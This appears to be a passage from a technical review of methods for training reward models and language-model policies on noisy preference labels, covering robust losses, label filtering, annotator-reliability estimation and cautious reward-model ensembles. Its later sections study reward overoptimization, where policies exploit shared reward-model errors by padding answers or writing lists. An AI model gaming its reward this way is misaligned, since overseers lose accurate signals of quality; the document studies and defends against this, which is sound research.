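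They also compare PORT with other ways of limiting the influence of suspicious pairs. One is winsorized DPO, which limits the influence of outlying pairs and is named after the statistical practice of pulling extreme values in to a limit. The method has since been renamed, and *CompassDPO* (2026) describes it as using the implicit reward gap to steer training, so it too depends on the model's own scores to identify suspicious labels.

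*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) drops pairwise fitting. Its method, SARA, was built for simulated control tasks such as robot movement. SARA puts the preferred clips in one set and the rejected clips in another, and discards the pairings. A network learns a single vector to summarize each set, and the reward for new behaviour is its cosine similarity to the preferred set's vector. Random flips put some bad clips in the preferred set and some good ones in the rejected set, which brings the two vectors closer together but should leave the direction from one to the other roughly unchanged.

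Policies trained with SARA performed about equally well with 0 to 20% of the labels flipped, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. With 40% flipped, every method got worse, and at low error rates some competitors beat SARA on individual datasets. SARA might not transfer well to language. In a control task, all clips are attempts at the same task, but a losing answer to an easy question can be better than a winning answer to a hard one, and SARA would still group it with the bad examples.

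### What still needs tuning

None of these methods takes the flip rate as an input, but most have a setting that stands in for it:

| Method | Settings | Values used | Connection to the flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPO | None beyond $\beta$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | Must be below one half on every pair |
| ROPO | $\alpha$ and the share of pairs to discard | 14 and 20% | The share assumes that 20 to 30% of labels are wrong |
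| Dr. DPO | $\beta'$ | 1 | The best value falls as flips increase |
| DPO-PRO | $\rho$, plus soft labels | 0.008 to 0.3 | Larger values mostly held up better under noise on UltraFeedback |
| PORT | $\rho$ and $\gamma$ | 0.3 and 1.5 | Chosen by search on held-out pairs |
| SARA | Number of subsets per set | 2 | Little effect on results |

Choosing these settings takes less knowledge than choosing $\varepsilon$ for the corrected loss. A developer can try several values and keep the one whose reward model ranks held-out pairs most accurately, even if some held-out labels are flipped. The error count is a symmetric loss, so with enough held-out pairs, uniform flips shrink the differences in error between settings without changing their order.

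Held-out accuracy does not measure whether the gaps are the right size, so a developer using DPO also has to compare the policies' outputs. Held-out accuracy also does not protect against systematic errors that the held-out labels share with the training labels.

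## Removing, relabelling or down-weighting suspect labels

A correction for the average flip rate treats right and wrong labels alike. The methods below instead estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then drop it, reverse it or give it less weight. This can work better than any correction for the average if the estimates are good, but bad estimates lead to deleting good data, often from the pairs the model could have learned most from.

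### Why wrong labels stand out

Correct labels on similar pairs push a network in the same direction, while random wrong labels push it in different directions. The network therefore fits the correct labels first, and the wrong labels have a high loss until it memorizes them individually.

*Two Minds Better Than One* looked for this signal in HH-RLHF by training a reward model for several epochs (passes through the data) and recording each pair's loss in every epoch. Most pairs had a low, steady loss. Some had a high loss throughout, and the model usually ranked them against the label. Others had a loss that swung widely, and the model's predictions on them stayed close to chance. Training a reward model on only the easiest-to-fit half of the pairs led to a better policy than training it on all of them.

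A high loss doesn't prove a label is wrong, though. In one of the researchers' hard-to-fit examples, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the label favours practical advice over a refusal. They suggest such labels may contradict human values. But annotators judged part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness alone, and by that criterion the label may well be right.

The signal also fades as the network memorizes the wrong labels. If wrong labels are consistent with one another, the network learns them as early as the right ones.

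### Filtering by confidence

The simplest filter keeps only pairs on which a reward model is confident. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried this in their T5 experiments. They computed confidence as $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, where $|\Delta|$ is the gap between the gold rewards of the two responses, and dropped every pair below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed pairs with gaps smaller than 1.39, which were more than half of the data. The policy still improved on both tasks and at every flip rate when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, because those errors fall mostly on pairs with small gaps. At a threshold of 0.99, too little data remained and the policy got worse.

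No threshold helped against random flips, because this filter uses only the size of the gap, and random flips are as common on easy pairs as on close ones. Checking whether each label agrees with the gold reward would have removed every wrong label, but nobody has a gold reward in practice. Checking agreement with a learned reward instead does help to identify random flips.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried a learned filter on real labels without added noise. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO, kept the pairs whose learned reward gap exceeded a threshold, and trained again on those. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the policy's responses with the starting model's. Filtering raised DPO's win rate from 57.7% to 62.6% on Reddit summaries but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% on the HH-RLHF dialogues.

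How strongly must a model contradict a label before the label is probably a flip? Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label, and suppose the model is accurate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that nobody flipped the label is

$$w = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a label is still 60% likely to be genuine when the reward model scores the rejected response 1 point above the chosen one. The probability drops below one half only when that gap exceeds $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, here 1.39 points. A filter that drops every label the model disagrees with therefore deletes many genuine labels on close comparisons. It also exaggerates reward gaps, because if judges split 80 to 20 on a pair, dropping the 20 makes them look unanimous.

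### Two reward models that select for each other

A model that filters its own training data can get stuck. If it wrongly doubts a label, it stops learning from that label and never finds out. Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), the method in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trains two reward models side by side to avoid this:

1. At the start of each epoch, sort the pairs from easy to hard by reward gap, so that both models learn the easy ones first.
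2. In each batch, let each model select the pairs with the largest reward gap in favour of the label. The share to select is normally one minus the estimated flip rate.
3. Update each model on the pairs that the *other* model selected.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B reward models and random flips of 0, 20 and 40%. The baselines were the ordinary loss and reward-model versions of cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. The headline gain over the ordinary loss, 9.94 points, is for models trained on HH-RLHF with 40% flips and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known answers. These are the accuracies behind it:

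| RewardBench section | Ordinary loss | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Chat Hard | 44.1% | 34.9% |
| Safety | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning | 72.5% | 86.2% |
| Overall, as published | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| Plain average of the four sections | 67.3% | 68.8% |

The gain comes almost entirely from reasoning, while accuracy fell on safety and on the deliberately tricky chat comparisons. No fixed weighting of the four sections produces both of the published overall scores. A plain average gives a gain of 1.5 points, not the published 9.94.

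On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, CRM's gain at 40% flips was only 1.1 points. On RewardBench, the published gain for models trained on HH-RLHF was even larger without added flips (11.1 points). Averaged over all test sets, CRM's lead over the ordinary loss was 4.4 points with no added flips and 4.8 points with 40%. Much of the benefit therefore depends little on the flips the researchers added.

The DPO version gives better evidence. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the CRM policy's answers to reference answers in 80% of helpfulness comparisons, against 70% for plain DPO and 75% for rDPO. On summaries, the figures were 43% for CRM and 29% for both DPO and rDPO.

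In an ablation on HH-RLHF, training each of two models on data selected by the other worked better than letting each select its own. The exchange helps because the two models make different accidental mistakes, though they share any bias in the labels.

### Leaving some labels unmatched

SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, compares a label with the model's scores for both the labelled response and similar responses. It uses optimal transport, which finds the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The method works on responses rated one at a time, not on preference pairs.

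A frozen language model turns each response $i$ into a vector $z_i$. Assigning the label $r_i$ to the predicted score $\hat r_j$ then costs

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

which is low only if the two responses are similar and the label fits the prediction. The method looks for the cheapest plan $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the amount of label $i$ assigned to prediction $j$:

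$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i,j}T_{ij} = \kappa,\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}\le \tfrac1N,\qquad \sum_i T_{ij}\le \tfrac1N$$

Ordinary optimal transport sets $\kappa = 1$, so every label must be assigned. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the plan can leave out a fifth of them. Suppose a response is labelled "bad" but resembles many responses that the model scores as good. The plan omits this label because the only predictions that match it are far away. The model then takes a training step on the assigned labels, and the process repeats. The best $\kappa$ was close to one minus the flip rate.

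Pan and colleagues turned the ratings in three datasets into good-or-bad labels, flipped some of the training labels, and trained a small network on frozen embeddings. They compared SelectiveRM with ordinary training and 15 methods for noisy labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.063 with SelectiveRM and 0.066 with the best other method. The corresponding errors were 0.120, 0.107 and 0.108 on UltraFeedback, and 0.089, 0.057 and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectiveRM's error was therefore much lower than that of ordinary training but only slightly lower than that of the best alternative. Using SelectiveRM to train a Qwen2.5-7B policy raised its safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745.

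The embeddings came from an existing reward model, so responses that are close together may be similar in quality, which would make wrong labels easier to spot than with a general-purpose model. It is also puzzling that an ablation without the distance term did nearly as well, with an error of 0.065 on HelpSteer. As described, nothing in that version connects a label to its own text, so it should not be able to learn which responses are good. The description presumably omits something the code does.

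### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can also look for unreliable annotators. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the noisy likelihood loss but gives each annotator $k$ a separate reliability $\eta_k$, equal to one minus that annotator's flip rate. It learns these reliabilities together with the policy by expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps.

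The E-step computes a confidence for each label. It is the Bayes formula above, with the annotator's own reliability:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The M-step sets each annotator's reliability to the average confidence of that annotator's labels, and trains the policy on the loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\,w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

A label with a confidence of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a vote for the response it names and 0.7 of a vote for the other, so any confidence below one half partly reverses the label. In practice, Cao and colleagues update the reliabilities slightly after each batch, using a moving average.

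Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carl, have true reliabilities of 95%, 80% and 60%. For simplicity, suppose also that the model gives its preferred response in every pair a 0.9 probability of being better, and that it is right in 90% of pairs. Ana's labels then agree with the model's ranking $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05 = 86\%$ of the time, Ben's 74% and Carl's 58%.

Start everyone at 0.9, as Cao and colleagues do. A label that agrees with the model gets a confidence of $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$, and one that contradicts it gets $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. Ana's new reliability is $0.86\times0.988 + 0.14\times0.5 = 0.92$. Repeating the two steps separates the three:

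| Update | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 78% |
| 2 | 93% | 83% | 68% |
| 3 | 94% | 82% | 63% |
| Limit | 95% | 80% | 60% |

Suppose Ana prefers response 1 in a new pair, Ben and Carl prefer response 2, and the model rates the two equally ($p = 0.5$). The confidence in each label then equals that judge's reliability, so response 1 narrowly wins with $0.95 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1.55$ votes out of 3. If the model could fit this pair freely, repeated updates would settle at a 54% preference for response 1, while ordinary DPO would fit 33%. The Dawid-Skene method of 1979, on which RE-PO builds, would give 76%. It assumes one true answer per pair, whereas RE-PO's loss allows even error-free judges to differ.

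The example assumed a model that was already right, but in practice the model learns from the same labels. The labels alone can't determine whether its preferences are correct or reversed, because reversing them all and replacing each $\eta_k$ by $1-\eta_k$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting the reliabilities above one half makes the method favour the preferences that most labels support. Cao and colleagues also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to give wrong labels high confidence. With DPO, every implicit reward gap is zero at the start, so every label begins with a confidence of 0.9 and the loss equals the smoothed loss with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Confidence in suspect labels falls later, based on what the model has learned from the other labels.

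For their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used responses to UltraFeedback prompts, without added flips. The data did not identify annotators, so they treated all labels as coming from one. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with reference answers, these were the win rates after adjusting for length:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
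|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO, a loss that ignores extreme outliers | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The gain for Mistral depends on the starting reliability. The win rate was about 31% when this was set to 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9.

They also trained on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. These gains are about as large as those with a single imaginary annotator, so it is unclear how much giving each annotator a separate reliability contributed. Training on MultiPref with one shared reliability would measure that contribution.

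### Flip rates and error terms for each pair

Annotators are not equally reliable on everything, and many datasets don't record who they were. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a flip rate for each pair from its length, perplexity and implicit reward, using logistic regression. They put this rate into the noisy likelihood loss and alternate between updating the regression and updating the policy. Relative to DPO, the weight of a pair is multiplied by

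$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}$$

An estimated flip rate of one half removes the pair from training, and a higher one reverses its label.

With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, the method's accuracy on clean test pairs was 67% with 10% of labels flipped and 71% with 40% flipped. At 40%, the best of five baselines (DPO, SimPO, ROPO, cDPO and rDPO) reached 54%. At the same flip rate, the method reached 79% with Llama-3.1-8B and 78% with Mistral-7B, compared with 67% and 64% for the best baselines.

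But the added noise suited the method. Xu and colleagues generated it with a logistic model on the same kinds of features and flipped every pair that the model scored above 0.8, so anyone who knew the rule could have undone the flips. They made the task harder by restricting their method to the length features in these runs, but the errors still followed the type of rule that the method is designed to detect. Without added flips, the method raised Pythia's accuracy from 68% with DPO to 73%, while the win rate stayed at 67%.

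Bukharin and colleagues make no assumption about what causes errors, only that they are rare. Their method, R3M, gives every pair its own error term $\delta_i$ and charges a penalty $\lambda$ for using it:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_i \big[-\log\sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\,\big]$$

where $g_i$ is the reward gap in favour of the label. For a fixed reward model, the best error term is

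$$\delta_i = \max\!\big(\log(1/\lambda - 1) - g_i,\ 0\big)$$

After this substitution, a pair's weight in training is the smaller of its ordinary weight, $\sigma(-g_i)$, and $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a label that the model contradicts by 4 points has a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.98. R3M therefore limits the influence of suspect labels but never removes the labels.

Its guarantee covers only rare errors. The bound on the squared error of the learned reward includes a term proportional to the share of corrupted labels, so with 20% of labels flipped, the bound doesn't shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

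Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with three kinds of label noise. The first consisted of errors on close pairs, the second came from judging clips mostly by their last moments, and the third flipped the labels on the clearest pairs. R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings, though often by less than the spread between runs. Flips on the clearest pairs did the most damage. When a quarter of the labels were flipped this way, the ordinary loss gave the simulated cheetah 9% of the return possible with the true reward, and R3M gave it 21%.

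In the same Llama-2-7B set-up as the filter, R3M had a win rate of 64.1% on dialogues and 62.1% on summaries, about 4 points higher than DPO on each. It also avoided the loss that filtering caused on dialogues. R3M gave a nonzero error term to only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs. Careful relabellers reverse about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, so the 1.2% is not an estimate of the flip rate.

### Good labels that look wrong

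A correct label on a difficult pair has a high loss because the model hasn't yet learned what makes it correct. For example, most reward models will score an elegant proof with a subtle gap above a clumsy but sound one, so the label of an expert who chose the sound proof will have a high loss. CRM's drop on Chat Hard may be an example of this, since that section contains comparisons designed to mislead. When a filter wrongly discards such labels, the discarded data contain many close calls and specialist questions, and experts who review them uphold most of the labels.

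A biased model flags the labels that correctly contradict its bias. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the padded answer in 70% of the pairs in which the concise one is better, and the model learns the same preference. The filter then drops the 30% of labels that were right and leaves only wrong labels on those pairs. To detect this, a developer can compare how often the discarded and the kept labels favour the shorter response. If the discarded labels favour it much more often, experts should relabel pairs of concise and padded answers from both groups. If the model is biased in this way, they will uphold the discarded labels and reverse the kept ones.

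When most labels are sound, filters can also catch labels that wrongly favour padded responses. In one UltraFeedback example, both responses classified a text correctly, but one then invented and answered further questions. The label favoured that response, and RE-PO gave the label a confidence of 0.037.

People with a consistent minority view also look like careless annotators. If a fifth of annotators want medical answers to start with a warning, the model learns the majority's taste and a filter removes the minority's labels. RE-PO goes further by lowering its reliability estimate for these annotators on every topic, and it may reverse their labels on medical questions. The discarded labels will then be concentrated in one topic or among a few people, and will agree with one another, unlike random mistakes. Relabelling reveals this problem only if the panel includes people who hold the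 minority view, because experts who all share the majority's taste would approve the deletions.

### Checking the discarded labels

A developer should save the discarded pairs and have experts relabel about 150 of them, mixed with 150 retained pairs. The experts should not see the original labels or know which group a pair came from. This measures the share of wrong labels in each group to within about 8 percentage points. If a method only lowers weights, the 20% of pairs with the lowest weights can serve as the discarded group.

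The cost of flips, worked out earlier for the corrected loss, gives a rough test of whether the filter is worth using. A set of $n$ labels with flip rate $\varepsilon$ is worth about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong and the filter discards a fifth of the pairs:

| Share of discarded labels that are wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 34% | Keep them |
| 34% to 70% | Drop them |
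| Above 70% | Reverse them |

These thresholds assume that labels are flipped at random and that all pairs are equally valuable. They are too lenient if the filter discards the only pairs that cover a difficult subject.

A filter that works well on average can also be biased against certain labels. If 60% of the discarded labels are wrong overall but only 20% of those favouring the shorter response are, the filter is useful in general but harms concise answers by discarding mostly correct labels in their favour. With 30 relabelled pairs in a subgroup, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so a subgroup where bias is suspected needs its own, larger sample.

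## Taking a cautious score from several reward models

No filter catches every wrong label, so a reward model will still score some responses too high. A developer can train several reward models and trust a high score only when most of them give it. This protects the policy from mistakes that one model makes alone, but not from a *shared error*, which all the models make on the same response.

### How optimization finds the errors

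A flipped label raises the learned reward of the worse response and of others like it. Other flips lower the rewards of good responses, so the errors may average to zero over all responses. But the policy moves toward the highest-scoring responses, whose scores are especially likely to be inflated.

If 100 responses are equally good and each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score overstates the truth by 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 responses, the average overstatement is 3.9 points.

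This does no harm when all the responses are equally good, but it does when the reward model makes larger errors on worse responses, perhaps because its training data contain few like them. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are strange, with a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring of 10 responses is ordinary about 98% of the time. The best-scoring of 10,000 is almost always strange, so choosing from 10,000 responses instead of 10 lowers the true reward from about 1 to about 0.

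### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$ that $J$ reward models give a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac1J\sum_j r_j,\qquad R_{\min} = \min_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1J\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2$$

The mean is not a cautious score, because one model's large overestimate can still carry a bad response to the top. The minimum and the variance penalty are both forms of pessimism, and $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement. Here are five models' scores for three responses, with the winner under each rule in bold:

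| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 9 | **3.0** | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.6 | **2.0** | 1.9 |
| C | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | **2.3** |

A has the highest mean because one model gives it a 9. B has the highest minimum, but the variance penalty counts a score far above the others against it as much as one far below. C wins under the variance penalty when $\lambda$ is above 0.17, even though one model gives it only 1.5. B wins when $\lambda$ is between about 0.05 and 0.17, and A wins below that.

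In the example with strange responses, caution makes a large difference if the models' errors are independent. When five such models score the 10,000 responses, the mean still picks a strange response about 85% of the time, the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ about 18% of the time, and the minimum about 5%. If all five models made identical errors, every rule would pick the same response as a single model, almost always a strange one.

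The cautious rules also need the models' rewards to share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry model does not set one, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others. The mean would still rank the answers correctly, but the minimum would usually be that one model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which keeps every model's rewards centred near zero.

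### The case for caution: random flips

Coste and colleagues were the first to test these rules against overoptimization in language models, using models that are small by today's standards. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward and labelled the pairs. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

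The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4. Without flipped labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimization. With 25% of labels flipped, the gold reward eventually fell when responses were selected by the mean score, but not when they were selected by the minimum or the variance-penalized score.

The ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% without flips and 75% with them, compared with the average single reward model. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward has no natural zero. They also apply to all three rules, so much of the gain may come from using five models rather than from scoring cautiously.

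Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models' scores differed for each of the policy's responses. With flipped labels, the variance of these scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the explanation that optimizing the mean lets the policy drift toward responses that some of the models overrate.

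The ensemble works even though all five models trained on the same flipped labels, because it can remove some of the variation that the flips introduced. The models' scores varied much more from the outset than those of models trained on clean labels. Changing the seed still cannot average out an error that a flip causes in every model.

Four models gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little. The ensembles also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

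### Weaker results with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with real human preferences. They suspected that models which start from the same pretrained network make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members differ in pretraining with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning.

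The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they ranked different responses highest. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks at 2.88 on average. The same summaries averaged 2.63 under models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 under models from a different one, while a random summary averaged 0.67. Checking the scores against models that shared the same pretraining therefore revealed only about half of the overestimate found with the other models.

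To measure quality, they used a larger T5 reward model and counted how often it preferred the selected response to one from the original policy. The ensembles in this table have five members with different pretraining:

| Score used for selection | Summaries, 220M models | Summaries, 3B models | Dialogues, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | **90.0%** | **81.6%** |
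| Mean − standard deviation | **73.1%** | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The ensembles beat single models, but taking the mean usually worked as well as the cautious scores or better. The cautious scores did slightly better only with small models on summaries. With the 3-billion-parameter models, taking the mean of an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3% on summaries and 80.5% on dialogues, roughly halfway between a single model and the more diverse ensemble.

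Reinforcement learning exposed the reward models' weaknesses more clearly. On the dialogues, with 220-million-parameter reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger model's average score for the resulting policies changed as follows:

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
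| Mean, same pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean − standard deviation, different pretraining | 1.70 | 0.64 |

All four policies got worse, so none of the ensembles eliminated overoptimization. Different pretraining helped a lot, but subtracting the standard deviation worsened the more diverse ensemble's result.

The policies also learned habits that no combination of these models was likely to stop. In the human preference data for dialogues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Training on each of three ensemble members alone had the same effect. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. On a third task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out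 numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the ensemble favours such features because its members agree in favouring them. The list result is a little less conclusive, because only three of the five members produced that many lists on their own. Taking the minimum score might therefore have led to fewer lists, but the researchers report this comparison only for the mean.

### Why the two studies disagree

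The experiments contain different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues labelled their data with the gold reward, then flipped some labels at random. If the gold reward favours lists, a policy that writes lists counts as a success. Their method can detect errors from flipped labels, small models and limited data, which vary more between models than a shared preference for lists does. When humans provide the labels and an outside evaluator checks the results, such shared preferences count as failures.

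The studies also differ in model size and optimization strength. A 44-million-parameter reward model trained on noisy labels is erratic, and best-of-12,500 sampling creates many chances for a large error. Eisenstein and colleagues used larger models and at most 64 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2. They found that caution helped with the smallest models, and they attributed this to higher variance.

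For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues plotted the gold reward over a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed KL coefficient, which gives the policy more time to exploit the reward model.

The results are therefore mostly compatible. Caution helps when the models' individual errors are large, but it helps little when the models share the same errors. A direct test would be to flip a quarter of the *human* labels and compare the rules under strong optimization, with both kinds of ensemble.

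### What disagreement cannot reveal

A variance penalty relies on reward models disagreeing more where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found this connection to be weak. They trained ensembles from one pretrained model, giving each member a random half of the comparisons. They used another reward model, trained on the full dataset, to generate the labels, so that the correct answers were known. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.36 at best.

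In an experiment with real human labels, they also used disagreement between the members to choose which summary comparisons to label next. With 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that shared pretraining made the members too similar, an explanation that Eisenstein and colleagues later tested.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limits mathematically. Let $e_j$ be the error of model $j$ on a response. Suppose each error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between two models' errors averages $\rho$. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the variance of the ensemble's error:

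$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding models shrinks the first term, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. An ensemble of $J$ models is equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, and no ensemble, however large, is equivalent to more than two.

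If the models also agree on where zero is, the expected variance among their scores is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

This and the variance of the ensemble's error always add up to $\sigma^2$. So for a fixed size of individual error, *more* disagreement means a more accurate average. Penalizing disagreement makes sense only if $\sigma$ differs between responses, as it did between the ordinary and the strange ones, so that high disagreement marks the responses on which every model tends to make larger errors.

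The scores also cannot show how large the shared error is. Suppose five models all give a padded answer an 8. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and each model overrates padding by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to the true quality of a response and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all scores unchanged. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer or a careful human judgement.

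### How much a search can exploit

Optimization amplifies whatever error remains. Suppose a policy generates $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen response's score overstates its quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v\,\log K}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

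plus any constant error that applies to all answers to the prompt. The loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this amount, and the constant error drops out. With $K = 100$, the bounds on overstatement, in units of $\sigma$, are:

| Correlation of errors | One model | Five models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.03 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.03 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| 0.9 | 3.03 | 2.91 | 2.88 |

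At a correlation of 0.5, going from one model to five lowers the bound by 22%, and adding more models, however many, lowers it by at most another 7 percentage points. Searching over more candidates easily cancels this reduction. With 10,000 candidates, the bound for five models is 3.32, which is higher than the bound for one model with 100 candidates.

These are upper limits, and they assume that the errors stay as small and as well centred as they were on the original candidates. Training can break this assumption by moving the policy toward responses that the models score less accurately. Afrin and Shihab exclude that case from their guarantee.

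*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the learned reward is close to the gold reward on the base model's responses, the gain from optimizing it carries over to the gold reward. The paper also derives how fast an average of reward models approaches the gold reward. But averaging removes only the errors that cancel across models, so the result gives no protection against a bias they all share, such as one toward padded responses.

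### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured the correlation in practice with five reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A reward model from a different family, Llama, stood in for true quality. Two small language models each generated 32 candidates per prompt. An ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56.

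That may be too pessimistic, because the Llama model makes mistakes too. If it underrates a response, all four reward models appear to overrate that response, so its mistake looks like an error they share. A second measure of quality could remove this distortion, but only if its mistakes were independent of the Llama model's. On open-ended prompts, the rank correlation between Llama and Mistral reward models was −0.21.

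Using four reward models instead of one reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the other. The loss in quality compared with the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Some of this improvement may come from which models were added rather than how many, since the single model was always the same DeBERTa.

A second audit avoided both problems. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and tested all 31 combinations of five reward models. On average, using all five models instead of one increased the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Using all five also reduced overstatement.

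No rule clearly beat the plain mean. On the 120 test problems, the mean selected a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, the variance penalty and a weighting based on the models' covariances each selected one 13 times, and the best single model 9 times. About 1,100 problems would be needed to reduce the margin of error on these differences from about 3 percentage points to 1.

The generator was weak, and only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Choosing by mean score missed the correct answer on 32 of those 44. Other ways of combining the scores recovered at most one of those 32, so better reward models would probably help far more than better combination rules.

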